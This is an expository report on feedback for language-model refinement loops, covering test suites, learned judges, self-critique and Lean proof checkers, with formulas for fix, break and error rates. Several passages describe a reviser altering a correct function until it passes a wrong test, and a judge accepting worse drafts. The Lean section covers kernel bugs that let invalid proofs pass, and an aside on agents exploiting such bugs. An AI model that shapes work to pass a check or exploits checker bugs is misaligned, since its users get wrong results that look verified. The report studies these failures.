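# Learned judges and exact checkers as feedback for iterative refinement

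## The refinement loop and its sources of feedback

Iterative refinement aims to improve a language model's output through revision. The model writes a draft, the draft receives feedback, and a model uses that feedback to write a new version. The cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends it. People use these loops for computer programs, mathematical proofs, plans for software agents and ordinary prose. The feedback may come from a program that checks the draft mechanically, from another model that grades it, or from the model that wrote it. Any of these sources can give misleading feedback about whether the draft is good, some far more often than others, and the revision can introduce new errors. An extra round may therefore improve the output, make no difference, or make it worse.

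### The steps of the loop

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of the field, divide the process into an initial response, feedback and refinement. A working loop also needs a rule for stopping and a rule for choosing which draft to hand in. Write x for the request, y_k for the draft after k revisions, C for the source of feedback, and R for the reviser, meaning the model that turns a draft and its feedback into the next draft. Round k is then:

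D_k = C(x, y_k)

y_{k+1} = R(x, y_k, D_k)

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in nearly this form. The system translates English descriptions of engineering systems into SysMLv2, a formal modelling language, and D_k is the list of errors that a checking tool reports.

Refinement loops differ in the information they give the reviser. LaVoie and colleagues build a fresh prompt each round from the request, the current draft and its errors. *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) also appends all earlier drafts and feedback, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. Some loops skip the separate feedback step and give the reviser the draft with an instruction to correct any errors, which Kamoi and colleagues call direct refinement.

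Refinement loops also differ in how they end. The SysMLv2 loop stops when the checker reports zero errors. Others run a fixed number of rounds or stop when the feedback signals that no more work is needed. Loops commonly return the last draft by default, which is harmless when the loop stops at the first draft to pass a reliable check. But if the loop runs out of rounds, the last draft may well be worse than an earlier one. A keep-best rule instead keeps the best draft so far and replaces it only when a new one gets a better judgement.

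### One function, four sources of feedback

Suppose the request is for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Python's own statistics library can serve as the target. For an odd number of values it returns the middle one after sorting, and for an even number it returns the mean of the middle two, so [1, 3, 5, 7] gives 4.0. Here is a plausible first draft:

```python
def median(xs):
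    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

This is right for every list of odd length. For a list of even length it returns the upper of the two middle values, so [1, 3, 5, 7] gives 5.

A test suite runs the function on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected values. It returns a pass or fail for each test, usually with a message such as "expected 4.0, got 5", and the fraction of tests passed can serve as a score. The draft passes if every list in the suite has odd length. Even a widely used function can have inputs that nobody thought to test. A documentation change on the Python-checkins mailing list shows the library's own median function returning 16.35 for a list with two missing values (NaNs) and 18.75 after they are removed.

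The tests can also be wrong. *Safurai 001* (2023), a paper on a coding model, includes a conversation where the model writes a median function and adds two test cases. One gives 15.0 as the output for [-10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20]. The middle values after sorting are 6 and 10, so the median is 8, and a test based on that example would fail every correct function.

A proof checker checks a mathematical argument that the function meets a written specification for all inputs. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of work, describes the output as a triple of implementation, specification and proof, whereas ordinary code benchmarks require only an implementation that passes a finite set of tests. The checker returns acceptance or an error message, which typically points to the step it could not verify. If the specification requires the mean of the middle two, the draft above has no valid proof,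 so the checker will reject it even if it would pass a set of tests.

A proof checker can accept a wrong program if the specification is too weak. A natural specification for the median is that at least half the values in the list are no larger than the result and at least half are no smaller. The draft satisfies this for every non-empty list. For [1, 3, 5, 7] it returns 5, and three values are no larger than 5 and two are no smaller. A proof checker would correctly accept a proof that the draft meets this specification, even though the user wanted 4.0. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the opposite failure in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A correct program with a correct specification may fail to verify because it lacks a loop invariant (a statement that stays true on each pass through a loop) or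 a helper lemma.

A learned judge is a model, prompted or specially trained, that reads the function and estimates whether it is correct or good. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (2024) includes a simple judge prompt that gives the model a program and its specification and tells it to write "Correct" or "Incorrect". Other judges return a score out of ten or a probability, with or without an explanation. A judge needs no tests or formal specification, so people use judges for essays and plans as well as code. But the judge here does not run the function, so it may score the draft highly because the code is short and resembles many correct median functions, and overlook the one line that determines whether it is correct.

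In self-critique, a model is instructed to find faults in its own draft. The feedback is mostly prose, at best specific enough to act on, such as "for even lengths, average the two middle elements" when the draft is a median function. However, the critique may omit the even-length case for the same reason the draft did, and suggest adding a docstring instead.

### False accepts, false rejects, fixes and breaks

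The feedback can make two basic errors, and the reviser can make one. A false accept occurs when the feedback passes a wrong draft, as when a suite of odd-length lists passes the draft above. A false reject occurs when it fails a correct draft, as when the suite with the 15.0 test fails a correct median function. The reviser's error is a break, which turns a correct draft into a wrong one. The opposite is a fix, which turns a wrong draft into a correct one, here by adding a branch for even lengths.

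A wrong test could lead the reviser to break a correct function. Suppose a correct median function is run on the two test cases from *Safurai 001*. It passes the one that expects 3 for [3, 1, 2, 4, 5], but returns 8 on the other, which wrongly expects 15.0. The reviser gets the message "expected 15.0, got 8.0" and looks for a change that would produce 15.0. Moving both indices up by one makes the function average 10 and 20, so both tests pass and the loop stops. The new function returns 6 instead of 4 for [1, 3, 5, 7] and crashes on a list of two numbers.

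Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe this same sequence in general terms: a false reject, then a harmful repair, then a false accept. They give each kind of event a probability. In the letters that the rest of this account uses:

- False-accept rate: f = Pr(accept | the draft is wrong)
- False-reject rate: r = Pr(reject | the draft is correct)
- Fix rate: a = Pr(the next draft is correct | this draft is wrong and goes to the reviser)
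- Break rate: b = Pr(the next draft is wrong | this draft is correct and goes to the reviser)
- Discrimination: J = 1 − f − r

The fix rate and the break rate both count every draft that goes to the reviser, including those that come back unchanged. Other papers use different names for these rates; *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), for example, uses "recovery rate" for the fix rate and "harm rate" for the break rate.

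Discrimination, J, is the rate at which correct drafts are accepted (1 − r) minus the rate at which wrong ones are accepted (f). If every verdict is correct, J = 1. A judge that accepts nine drafts in ten regardless of quality has f = 0.9 and r = 0.1, so J = 0. It rarely rejects good work, but its verdicts give no information about whether a draft is correct.

These are averages over many tasks and drafts, and they can hide large differences among them. A test suite run ten times on the same deterministic function gives the same result each time. A learned judge may vary from one query to the next, so Wu and colleagues collect several votes on each draft. Their model treats the votes as independent given the draft's true state. They describe this assumption as a local approximation, because a verifier's error rate can differ between drafts and its votes can be correlated. For example, if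 a judge reliably overlooks the even-length case, all ten of its votes will wrongly accept a draft that fails only in that case.

### What an exact checker is exact about

An exact checker is a program whose verdict follows fixed rules and is always right about the property it tests. Proof checkers are exact checkers, and so are test suites if the property is "returns these values on these inputs". The suite with the 15.0 test is exact in this sense because it correctly reports that the function does not return 15.0.

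A proved property may not be the one the user wanted. *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the reference manual for the widely used proof assistant Lean, separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. For example, a definition of the median in the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Median_Of_Medians_Selection* takes the smaller of the two middle values when the list has even length, so the median of [1, 3, 5, 7] is 3. This convention is reasonable, and a program with a valid proof against it is correct under that definition, but a user who expected the behaviour of Python's library would get 3 instead of 4.0.

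*CLEVER* (2025), another benchmark for verified code, splits the two questions into separate tasks. The model must first write a specification from an English description and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. Then it must write the program and prove that the program meets the reference. Requiring the equivalence proof catches a model that writes itself an easy specification, but the benchmark still relies on the reference capturing the intent.

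The gap is wider for checkers that test something narrower than behaviour. The tool in the SysMLv2 loop checks that names resolve, types agree and ownership rules hold. One of LaVoie and colleagues' requests describes a blood glucose meter that must alert the user when its battery runs down. A model of the meter without this alert could pass all these checks.

So the values of f and r depend on what "correct" means. An exact checker has f = 0 and r = 0 for the stated property, but both can be well above zero for the property we want.

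### Three things called convergence

A claim that a loop "converges" can mean different things, one of which is that the text stops changing. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) studies a reviser that always picks the most probable next token and gets only the question and the current draft. If such a reviser reproduces its input exactly, it will do so in every later round, so the draft is a fixed point. According to the paper, this shows only that further revision is redundant. If this kind of reviser is given the three-line median function and told to copy the draft when it needs no correction, it may copy it, and the text will have converged on a function that returns 5 instead of 4 for [1, 3, 5, 7]. Conversely, a reviser can go on renaming variables in a correct function forever.

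The loop can also stop when the feedback score stops rising. *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) gives a rule that stops the loop at the first round in which the score, a number between 0 and 1, rises by less than a fixed amount δ. The loop must stop by round ⌊(1 − F₀)/δ⌋ + 1, where F₀ is the starting score, because each earlier round added at least δ and the total cannot pass 1. From a score of 0.6 with δ = 0.1, the loop runs for at most five rounds. This bound would hold even for scores drawn at random, so it does not show that the output is correct. In the break described above, the score rose from one test out of two to two out of two, the maximum, while the function went from correct to wrong.

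A user cares whether true correctness has stopped changing. For a single draft, this means that it stays correct or stays wrong. For a batch of N tasks, *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* gives the change in accuracy over a round as the number of fixes minus the number of breaks, divided by N. Accuracy therefore stays constant whenever fixes equal breaks, which can happen at 60% as well as at 100%, and individual drafts may still be switching between correct and wrong.

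This kind of movement can also occur while the score stays flat. If a suite contains the 15.0 test and a correct test that expects 4.0 for [1, 3, 5, 7], the correct function and the broken one with the shifted indices each pass one of the two tests. A reviser that responds only to the latest failure could alternate between the two functions indefinitely, with the score constant at one half.

A loop is monotone if true quality never falls from one round to the next. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), a paper on translating informal mathematics into formal statements, gives several conditions that ensure this. The simplest is that the loop never continues refining a correct version. In this report's terms, the feedback must have a false-reject rate of zero, and the loop must stop when the feedback accepts.

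### Origins in program synthesis

The loop is older than language models. In 2006 Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, had programmers write a program with holes in it and a specification of what the finished program should do. One solver fills the holes so that the program meets the specification on a small set of inputs. A second solver searches for an input on which the program and the specification differ. If it finds one, that counterexample joins the set and the cycle repeats. If none exists, the program is correct. With m bits of input there are only 2^m possible counterexamples, so the loop has to end. Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, in *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*, call a later version counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) notes, however, that CEGIS is sure to finish with a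 correct program when the space of candidates is finite, but may not when it is infinite. In 2023 many papers used language models instead of a solver to propose candidates, with feedback from code execution, from a proof assistant or, as in *SELF-REFINE*, from the model itself.

Besides the perfect verifier, the substitution gave up a guarantee that *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) explains: in CEGIS, every new candidate satisfies all the earlier counterexamples. Once [1, 3, 5, 7] is in the set, every later median function must handle it correctly. A language model may have the same counterexample in its prompt and still write a function that fails on it, so even with a perfect checker, a revision can fail on a case that an earlier one had fixed.

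## How error rates decide whether a loop converges

Suppose a reviser fixes 30% of the wrong drafts it gets and breaks 10% of the correct ones. Whether another round helps depends on how many drafts are already correct, which drafts go back for revision, and when the loop stops. A model with two states, correct and wrong, is enough to work this out for the common designs. Let Q be the share of drafts that are correct in a given round. Assume for now that the fix rate a, the break rate b, the false-accept rate f and the false-reject rate r stay the same from round to round, and that each verdict is an independent draw that depends only on whether the draft is correct.

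### Revising every draft

The simplest loop ignores verdicts and sends every draft to the reviser. A correct draft survives with probability 1 − b and a wrong one becomes correct with probability a, so accuracy after the next round is

Q' = (1 − b)Q + a(1 − Q)

The breaks, bQ, and the fixes, a(1 − Q), cancel out at the fixed point

Q* = a / (a + b)

If each revision fixes a wrong draft with probability a = 0.3 and breaks a correct one with probability b = 0.1, the fraction of correct drafts converges to 0.75. A batch that starts at 0.6 rises to 0.66 after one round and 0.696 after two. A batch that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.84 and then 0.804. The reviser is equally good in both cases, but the second batch has more correct drafts to break and fewer wrong ones to fix.

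Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 1 − a − b, so after t rounds

Q_t = Q* + (1 − a − b)^t (Q_0 − Q*)

Here the factor is 0.6, and the second batch's accuracy falls from 0.9 to about 0.76 in five rounds. If a + b is greater than 1, the factor is negative and accuracy alternates between above and below the fixed point. Otherwise it moves in only one direction, so a loop with constant rates can't improve for a few rounds and then get worse.

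Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives the condition for revision to raise accuracy as a > bQ/(1 − Q), where Q is the share of drafts that are correct, a is the share of wrong drafts the reviser fixes, and b is the share of correct drafts it breaks. The multiplier on b rises from 3 when 75% of drafts are correct to 19 when 95% are, so a revision step that helps a mediocre model can hurt a strong one. At 95%, a reviser that breaks more than about 5% of correct drafts will lower accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

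Both rates can change a lot with the reviser's prompt, information and tasks, so they don't describe the reviser alone. Reitich had one model solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again with another model's worked solutions in the prompt. Llama 3.2, given Mistral's solutions, fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but broke 114 of its 419 correct ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. With the roles swapped, Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and broke 10 of its 173 correct ones, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%.

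### Revising only rejected drafts

Now suppose the loop rechecks every draft in every round, with a fresh verdict each time, but revises only the ones the judge rejects. To become correct, a wrong draft needs a rejection followed by a fix, which has probability (1 − f)a. A correct draft breaks only after a false rejection, with probability rb. Putting these in place of a and b gives the fixed point

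Q* = (1 − f)a / ((1 − f)a + rb)

With the same reviser and a judge that is wrong one time in ten (f = r = 0.1), long-run accuracy rises from 75% to 0.27/0.28, or about 96%.

It's easier to see what the judge contributes by writing the fixed point as odds:

Q* / (1 − Q*) = (a/b) × (1 − f)/r

The reviser alone gives odds of 3 to 1, and the judge multiplies them by nine. If the judge has no discrimination (J = 0), then 1 − f = r and the multiplier is 1, so accuracy converges to the same value as without a judge, but more slowly.

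False rejects do more damage than false accepts in this design. Raising the false accept rate f from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the fixed point to 0.94, while raising the false reject rate r to 0.5 lowers it to 0.84. The loop can recover from a false accept because it checks the draft again in the next round. A false reject sends a correct draft to the reviser, which may introduce an error.

### Stopping at the first acceptance

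If the loop stops as soon as the judge accepts, a false accept is final. Take r = 0, so that correct drafts always pass, and let W be the probability that a draft that is wrong now ends up correct. The judge must first reject it. The reviser then either fixes it or produces another wrong draft with the same prospects:

W = (1 − f)[a + (1 − a)W]

Solving for W gives

W = (1 − f)a / (f + (1 − f)a)

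When the judge's false-accept rate f is 0.1, the probability W that the draft is fixed before the judge wrongly accepts it depends heavily on a, the chance that a revision fixes it. W is 0.64 at a = 0.2 but only 0.15 at a = 0.02. On a hard problem the draft stays wrong for many rounds, and the judge may accept it in any of them. To bring W back to 0.64 at a = 0.02, the judge would need a false-accept rate of about 1.1%. The same judge may therefore be good enough for easy problems and nearly useless for hard ones.

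Allowing false rejects changes less, provided the reviser rarely breaks things. A draft that is correct now ends up correct with probability

C = (1 − r) / (1 − r + rb(1 − W))

where W is still the value for r = 0, and a wrong draft's chance becomes W × C. With a = 0.2 and f = r = b = 0.1, C is 0.996. With r = 0.5 and b = 0.9 it drops to 0.76.

*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (Liu, Zheng et al., 2025) analyses a loop of this type that accepts a solution once it passes the model's own verification five times in a row. If the passes are independent, a wrong solution with a 60% chance of passing once has an 8% chance of passing all five times. The paper proves that if this combined false-accept rate is at least as high as the fix rate, a wrong solution ends up correct at most half the time.

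Liu and colleagues also compared this loop with one that revises in every round, whatever the verdict. The test used nine competition problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had failed to solve by majority vote over 128 attempts. The loop with five passes, which also gave up after ten consecutive failures, solved two. The loop that revised every round, for up to 80 rounds and with a majority vote over parallel runs, solved five. False accepts explain some of the difference, but they found that giving up too early was the bigger problem.

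This result is less surprising given the formulas. On a hard problem with a = 0.02, b = 0.01 and a wrong first draft, revising every round gives a 61% chance of being correct after 80 rounds. Stopping at the first acceptance with f = 0.1 gives about 15%. The majority vote helps further because correct runs agree on one answer while wrong runs tend to give different ones, so the vote can be right even when fewer than half the runs are.

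### Fresh samples and the precision ceiling

A system can also discard each rejected draft and start again from the original request. Suppose each fresh sample is correct with probability p. A sample is correct and accepted with probability p(1 − r), and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted samples that are correct is the precision ceiling:

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f)

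*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that the success rate with N samples is this ceiling multiplied by the probability that the judge accepts at least one of them. For p = 0.2, f = 0.1 and r = 0, the ceiling is 0.71. With ten samples, the success rate is already 0.69, while coverage, the probability that at least one sample is correct, is 0.89. With twenty samples, coverage rises to 0.99 but the success rate rises only to 0.71. Extra samples make the judge more likely to accept something, but they don't make an accepted sample more likely to be correct.

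A revision loop with the same numbers has exactly the same limit. Suppose the first draft is correct with probability p = 0.2 and the fix rate a is also 0.2. The first draft is correct and passes 20% of the time. It is wrong the other 80% of the time, and with W = 0.64 those cases add 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.51, for a total of 0.71. The limits match because a reviser with a = p does no better on a wrong draft than a model that never sees it.

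In this setting, revision gives higher final accuracy than resampling only if the fix rate a is greater than p. With p = 0.2 and f = 0.1, a fix rate of 0.4 raises final accuracy to 0.83 compared with resampling, while a fix rate of 0.05 lowers it to 0.45. In the second case, the model does worse when it sees the old draft and its feedback than when it starts over.

### What an exact checker changes

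With f = r = 0 for the tested property, a loop that stops on acceptance never revises a correct draft, so the break rate drops out. The share of wrong drafts shrinks by a factor of 1 − a each round:

Q_t = 1 − (1 − a)^t (1 − Q_0)

This loop's accuracy never falls, and it tends to 1 if a is above zero, though convergence can be slow. Starting from 50%, a loop with a = 0.3 passes 90% in five rounds, while one with a = 0.02 takes 80 rounds. If a = 0, accuracy stays at 50%.

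*The 4/δ Bound* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for a pipeline with a formal verifier. The pipeline has four stages and a final state, "Verified", which it never leaves. Each attempt completes the current stage with probability δ, so a stage takes 1/δ attempts on average and the whole pipeline takes 4/δ. For the range of δ that the paper reports as typical, 0.36 to 0.88, that is about 4.5 to 11 attempts. The pipeline is certain to finish eventually, but only if δ stays above zero. The verifier can't supply a proof step the model can't find.

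### When acceptance rises and accuracy falls

Without an exact checker, the people running a loop usually see the acceptance rate and not Q. Across correct and wrong drafts together, the acceptance rate is

A = (1 − r)Q + f(1 − Q) = f + JQ

If f and r are constant and J is positive, A and Q rise and fall together. If f drifts upward, A can rise while Q falls. For example, if Q falls from 0.8 to 0.7 while f rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and r stays at 0.1, the acceptance rate A rises from 0.74 to 0.78. Such a drift is plausible because a reviser that responds to a judge's feedback removes the faults the judge can detect, leaving wrong drafts whose faults the judge misses.

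Wu and colleagues describe one case from a loop they had deliberately sabotaged. The problem involved a charge for every ten minutes, and the first draft correctly gave $75. The judge accepted it in only four of eight votes. The reviser then worked from a corrupted copy of the problem that said 17 minutes, and changed the answer to $40. The judge still had the original problem, but it accepted the wrong answer in six of eight votes.

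The acceptance rate is also uninformative when J is close to zero. In one of Wu and colleagues' settings, with a Llama 3 8B judge, f was 0.36 and J was 0.03. By the formula, raising accuracy from 0 to 100% would raise the acceptance rate only from 0.36 to 0.39.

### Tests of the recurrence

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured both of the reviser's rates for 11 models. The Confidence Level is the probability that a correct answer stays correct, or 1 − b, and the Critique Score is the fix rate a. The models received no outside feedback and were only asked the question again. The table gives results for five of the models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, with the fixed point that the rates imply.

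| Model | Accuracy before | Fix rate a | Break rate b | Accuracy after one round | Fixed point a/(a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 0.449 | 0.083 | 78.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 0.338 | 0.044 | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.9% | 0.145 | 0.006 | 92.4% | 96.0% |
| GLM4 9B | 64.9% | 0.190 | 0.121 | 63.7% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 0.239 | 0.032 | 92.1% | 88.2% |

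GPT-4 Turbo changes fewer of its correct answers to wrong ones than Llama 3 8B does, yet it loses accuracy because it starts above its fixed point. It corrects about a quarter of its wrong answers, but it has very few to correct.

The prompt can also move the fixed point. When Yang and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to look for errors, its fix rate on GSM8K rose slightly, from 0.449 to 0.479, but its break rate rose from 0.083 to 0.223. This lowers the implied fixed point from 84% to 68%, below the model's starting accuracy. A prompt that stressed confidence had the opposite effect on both rates. Across their experiments, prompts that made a model better at fixing wrong answers usually made it worse at keeping right ones, and vice versa.

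Testing the recurrence requires checking whether the rates from one round predict accuracy in later rounds, because within a single round accuracy always moves towards the fixed point calculated from that round. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, ran this test on eight models of the GPT-4 Turbo generation and eight datasets covering maths, code, instruction following and question answering. They estimated the starting accuracy and both rates from one round, then compared the predicted accuracy curve with five actual rounds. The predicted and measured curves were close, and accuracy approached the predicted limit without passing it.

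Two further experiments on Llama 3 8B tested the theory more directly. In one, Yang and colleagues planted right and wrong answers to set the starting accuracy at six levels, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. Accuracy converged to the same value in all six cases, as the formula predicts. In the other, they simulated an exact checker by stopping revision as soon as an answer was correct. Accuracy then followed the exact-checker formula and rose above the limit of the ordinary loop.

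This is good evidence for the recurrence where the model revises every answer without feedback. The design also favours the theory, because each prompt contained only the question and the latest answer, so earlier rounds could not influence the next one. Yang and colleagues judged the fit by plotting the curves together, and they left loops with external feedback to future work. The formulas for loops that act on a learned judge's verdicts therefore have less direct support.

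### If the rates are not constant

The fix rate is an average over the drafts that are still wrong, so it can change as the loop fixes some of them. Suppose every first draft is wrong, half the tasks have a fix rate of 0.6, the other half have a fix rate of 0, and correct drafts never become wrong. The average fix rate in the first round is 0.3. Accuracy over the first three rounds is 30%, 42% and 47%, and it approaches 50%, because the fixable tasks leave the pool of wrong drafts and the average fix rate falls. If the fix rate stayed at 0.3, accuracy would be 30%, 51% and 66%, and would approach 100%.

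Wu and colleagues saw this kind of decline in a loop where revision worked well. The fix rate fell from 0.415 in the first round to 0.032 in the fifth. If the first-round rates had held, accuracy would have risen from 74% to about 94% after five rounds, but it reached 87.5%. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found nearly constant rates for Llama 3 8B. A likely reason for the difference is the break rate, which was only 0.02 in Wu and colleagues' loop. A reviser that breaks more correct drafts keeps returning easy tasks to the pool of wrong answers, which helps sustain the average fix rate.

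Fresh samples have the same limitation. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The measured solve rates for individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Rates can also change when conditions change. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues saw accuracy rise from 45% to 87% in two rounds. They then began corrupting the reviser's copy of each problem, and accuracy fell to 12% by round six. Rates measured in the first round would not have predicted this drop.

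A change in the mix of tasks has a similar effect. Reitich pooled the rates from arithmetic problems of five difficulty levels and used them to predict accuracy on a new sample. The predictions were off by an average of less than one percentage point when the mix stayed the same and about seven points when the sample contained only one level. Using separate rates for each level reduced the seven-point error to just under four points.

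### If verdicts are not independent

The loop that keeps rechecking has a fixed point of 96% only if each recheck gives an independent verdict. With a deterministic judge, a wrong draft that passes once will always pass, so the loop behaves as if it had stopped at the first acceptance. With a = 0.3, b = f = r = 0.1 and 60% of drafts correct at the start, it ends at about 89% correct instead of 96%, even if every revised draft gets an independent verdict.

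Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers by 5% relative to a single call, and for correct answers by 3%. The precision ceiling falls whenever acceptance of wrong answers rises proportionally more than acceptance of correct ones, so on the pooled figures the extra votes lowered it slightly. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same procedure reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate.

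Dependence between verdicts also distorts the error rates over time. In tests of self-verification, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models became less and less able to recognise the correct answers still in the loop. Selection alone could produce this decline. Suppose a judge has a 0.02 probability of wrongly rejecting each draft in one half of the correct drafts, and a 0.5 probability for each draft in the other half. Its average false-reject rate on the first check is 0.26. The correct drafts it rejects stay in the loop, and if the reviser left them unchanged, the false-reject rate among them on the next check would be 0.48.

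### If correctness is not all or nothing

Two wrong drafts may be very different distances from a correct one. In the pipeline from *The 4/δ Bound*, a draft in the first stage can't reach "Verified" in one attempt, however good the model is. Someone who recorded only whether drafts were verified would measure a fix rate of zero in each of the first three rounds and might conclude that the loop was stuck, even though with δ = 0.5 it would finish after eight attempts on average. A pass/fail record would also show no change when a revision adds a second bug to a failing function, although that bug may make the next fix harder.

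Reitich tested whether knowing only if an answer is correct is enough to predict the outcome of the next step. Mistral answered a problem, answered it again after seeing Llama 3.2's solution, and then passed the result to Qwen 2.5, which could keep or replace it. Predicting the final accuracy by multiplying the two steps' rates, pooled across problem types, gave errors of 12 percentage points on pairs of linear equations and 11 on the hardest arithmetic. Using separate rates for each problem type reduced these errors to about 2 and 6 points. Problem type therefore accounted for most of the error, but a sizeable error remained on the hardest arithmetic.

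## Proof checkers as feedback

In practice, proof assistants come closest to the ideal of an exact checker. All the experiments below use the proof assistant Lean.

### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a theorem is a type and a proof is a term of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the term has the right type. People and models usually build these terms with tactics, which are short commands such as "rewrite the goal with this equation" that Lean runs in order. After each tactic, Lean can display the proof state, which lists the available facts and the remaining goals. Once no goals remain, the tactics have built a complete term, and a small program called the kernel checks it.

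If a tactic fails, Lean returns an error message, such as an unknown lemma name, a type mismatch or an unsolved goal. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Fix, Not Just Resample*, give a minimal example with this proof state:

```
n : Nat
⊢ n + 0 = n
```

The first line introduces a natural number n, and the second is the goal. The rejected tactic is `rw [add_comm]`, which rewrites the goal using a + b = b + a. The error message is "motive is not type correct", which means the substitution would produce an ill-typed expression. A repair model gets the state, the tactic and the message, and returns `rw [Nat.add_zero]`. `Nat.add_zero` is the lemma n + 0 = n, so the rewrite turns the goal into n = n, which Lean closes automatically.

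The error in this example is illustrative. Lean would actually carry out the swap and leave 0 + n = n as the new goal, so the step would pass without bringing the proof any closer. Accepting a single tactic means only that the step is legal. The kernel's check of the finished term determines whether the theorem has been proved.

Rejections carry less information than acceptances. A rejected proof may need only one lemma name corrected, or the theorem may be false, and the error message often doesn't show which. Lean can also run out of time or memory on a valid proof, which in practice is a false rejection.

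### What can get past the kernel

The kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of how a model found it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that Lean's designers treat the elaborator, the component that turns source code into terms, as untrusted, so the kernel has to reject bad terms by itself. The kernel can therefore accept an invalid proof of the stated theorem only if the proof relies on an extra assumption or the kernel has a bug.

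Extra assumptions are easy to find. Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing proof or declare new axioms, potentially including the theorem itself. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that a theorem depends on. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026), a scheme for auditing Lean proofs, allows only Lean's three standard axioms at its "kernel verification" level. This restriction also rules out `native_decide`, a tactic that bypasses part of the kernel's work. A refinement loop can run the same check on every draft.

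Bugs in the checker are harder to rule out. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry` and Lean's kernel accepted it, but it was wrong. The kernel had skipped a check on certain type definitions, which made it possible to prove False, and any theorem follows from False. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report. An independent checker, nanoda, had also accepted the proof because the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug.

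Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported several such cases. An OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These cases show that a second implementation can help, but not how often independent checkers catch errors in ordinary use, because they came from a deliberate search for bugs.

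Lean now ships with four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a project with all of them (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction if the set theory behind that proof is consistent, though a bug in the compiler or runtime could still cause a wrong verdict. In *Riemann con leche*, its creator, Breitner (2026), recounts how people used it to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. He has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

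Nobody has measured the kernel's false-accept rate f. But the bugs above were reachable only through metaprogramming (code that passes definitions directly to the kernel), so a model writing ordinary tactics wouldn't have triggered them. Treating f as zero for the stated theorem is reasonable if the loop also checks the axioms and blocks this kind of code.

### Repairing single steps

Deng and colleagues tested how much error messages help when a model searches for a proof one tactic at a time. Their program keeps a queue of proof states and works on the most promising one. A small model proposes K tactics for that state, and Lean runs them. Each accepted tactic adds a new state to the queue. If Lean rejects a tactic, a second, 4-billion-parameter model tries up to R times to repair it. The search ends when it finds a complete proof or after 600 seconds.

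The table shows results on 1,990 Lean theorems from the LeanDojo benchmark. The times are averages over all theorems, including those the program failed to prove.

| K | No repair | One repair | Three repairs | Share of gain from first repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% (30 s) | 9.0% (30 s) | 9.4% (33 s) | 84% |
| 3 | 20.9% (55 s) | 23.8% (84 s) | 24.3% (97 s) | 84% |
| 5 | 29.9% (116 s) | 33.5% (192 s) | 34.0% (237 s) | 87% |
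| 8 | 34.8% (201 s) | 38.7% (367 s) | 38.8% (486 s) | 96% |

Repair helps at every K, and nearly all of the benefit comes from the first repair attempt. The pattern also held on Lean Workbook, a set of competition-style problems, with a weaker tactic generator. On the 89 test problems, the solve rate rose from 19.1% to 30.3% with one repair and 31.5% with two.

Repair looks less favourable when running times are similar. With K = 5 and one repair, the program proves 33.5% of theorems in 192 seconds per theorem. With K = 8 and no repair, it proves 34.8% in 201 seconds. Drawing more samples was therefore at least as good a use of the time here. Repair is clearly worthwhile only at K = 1, where it adds 1.9 percentage points and takes 0.6 seconds more.

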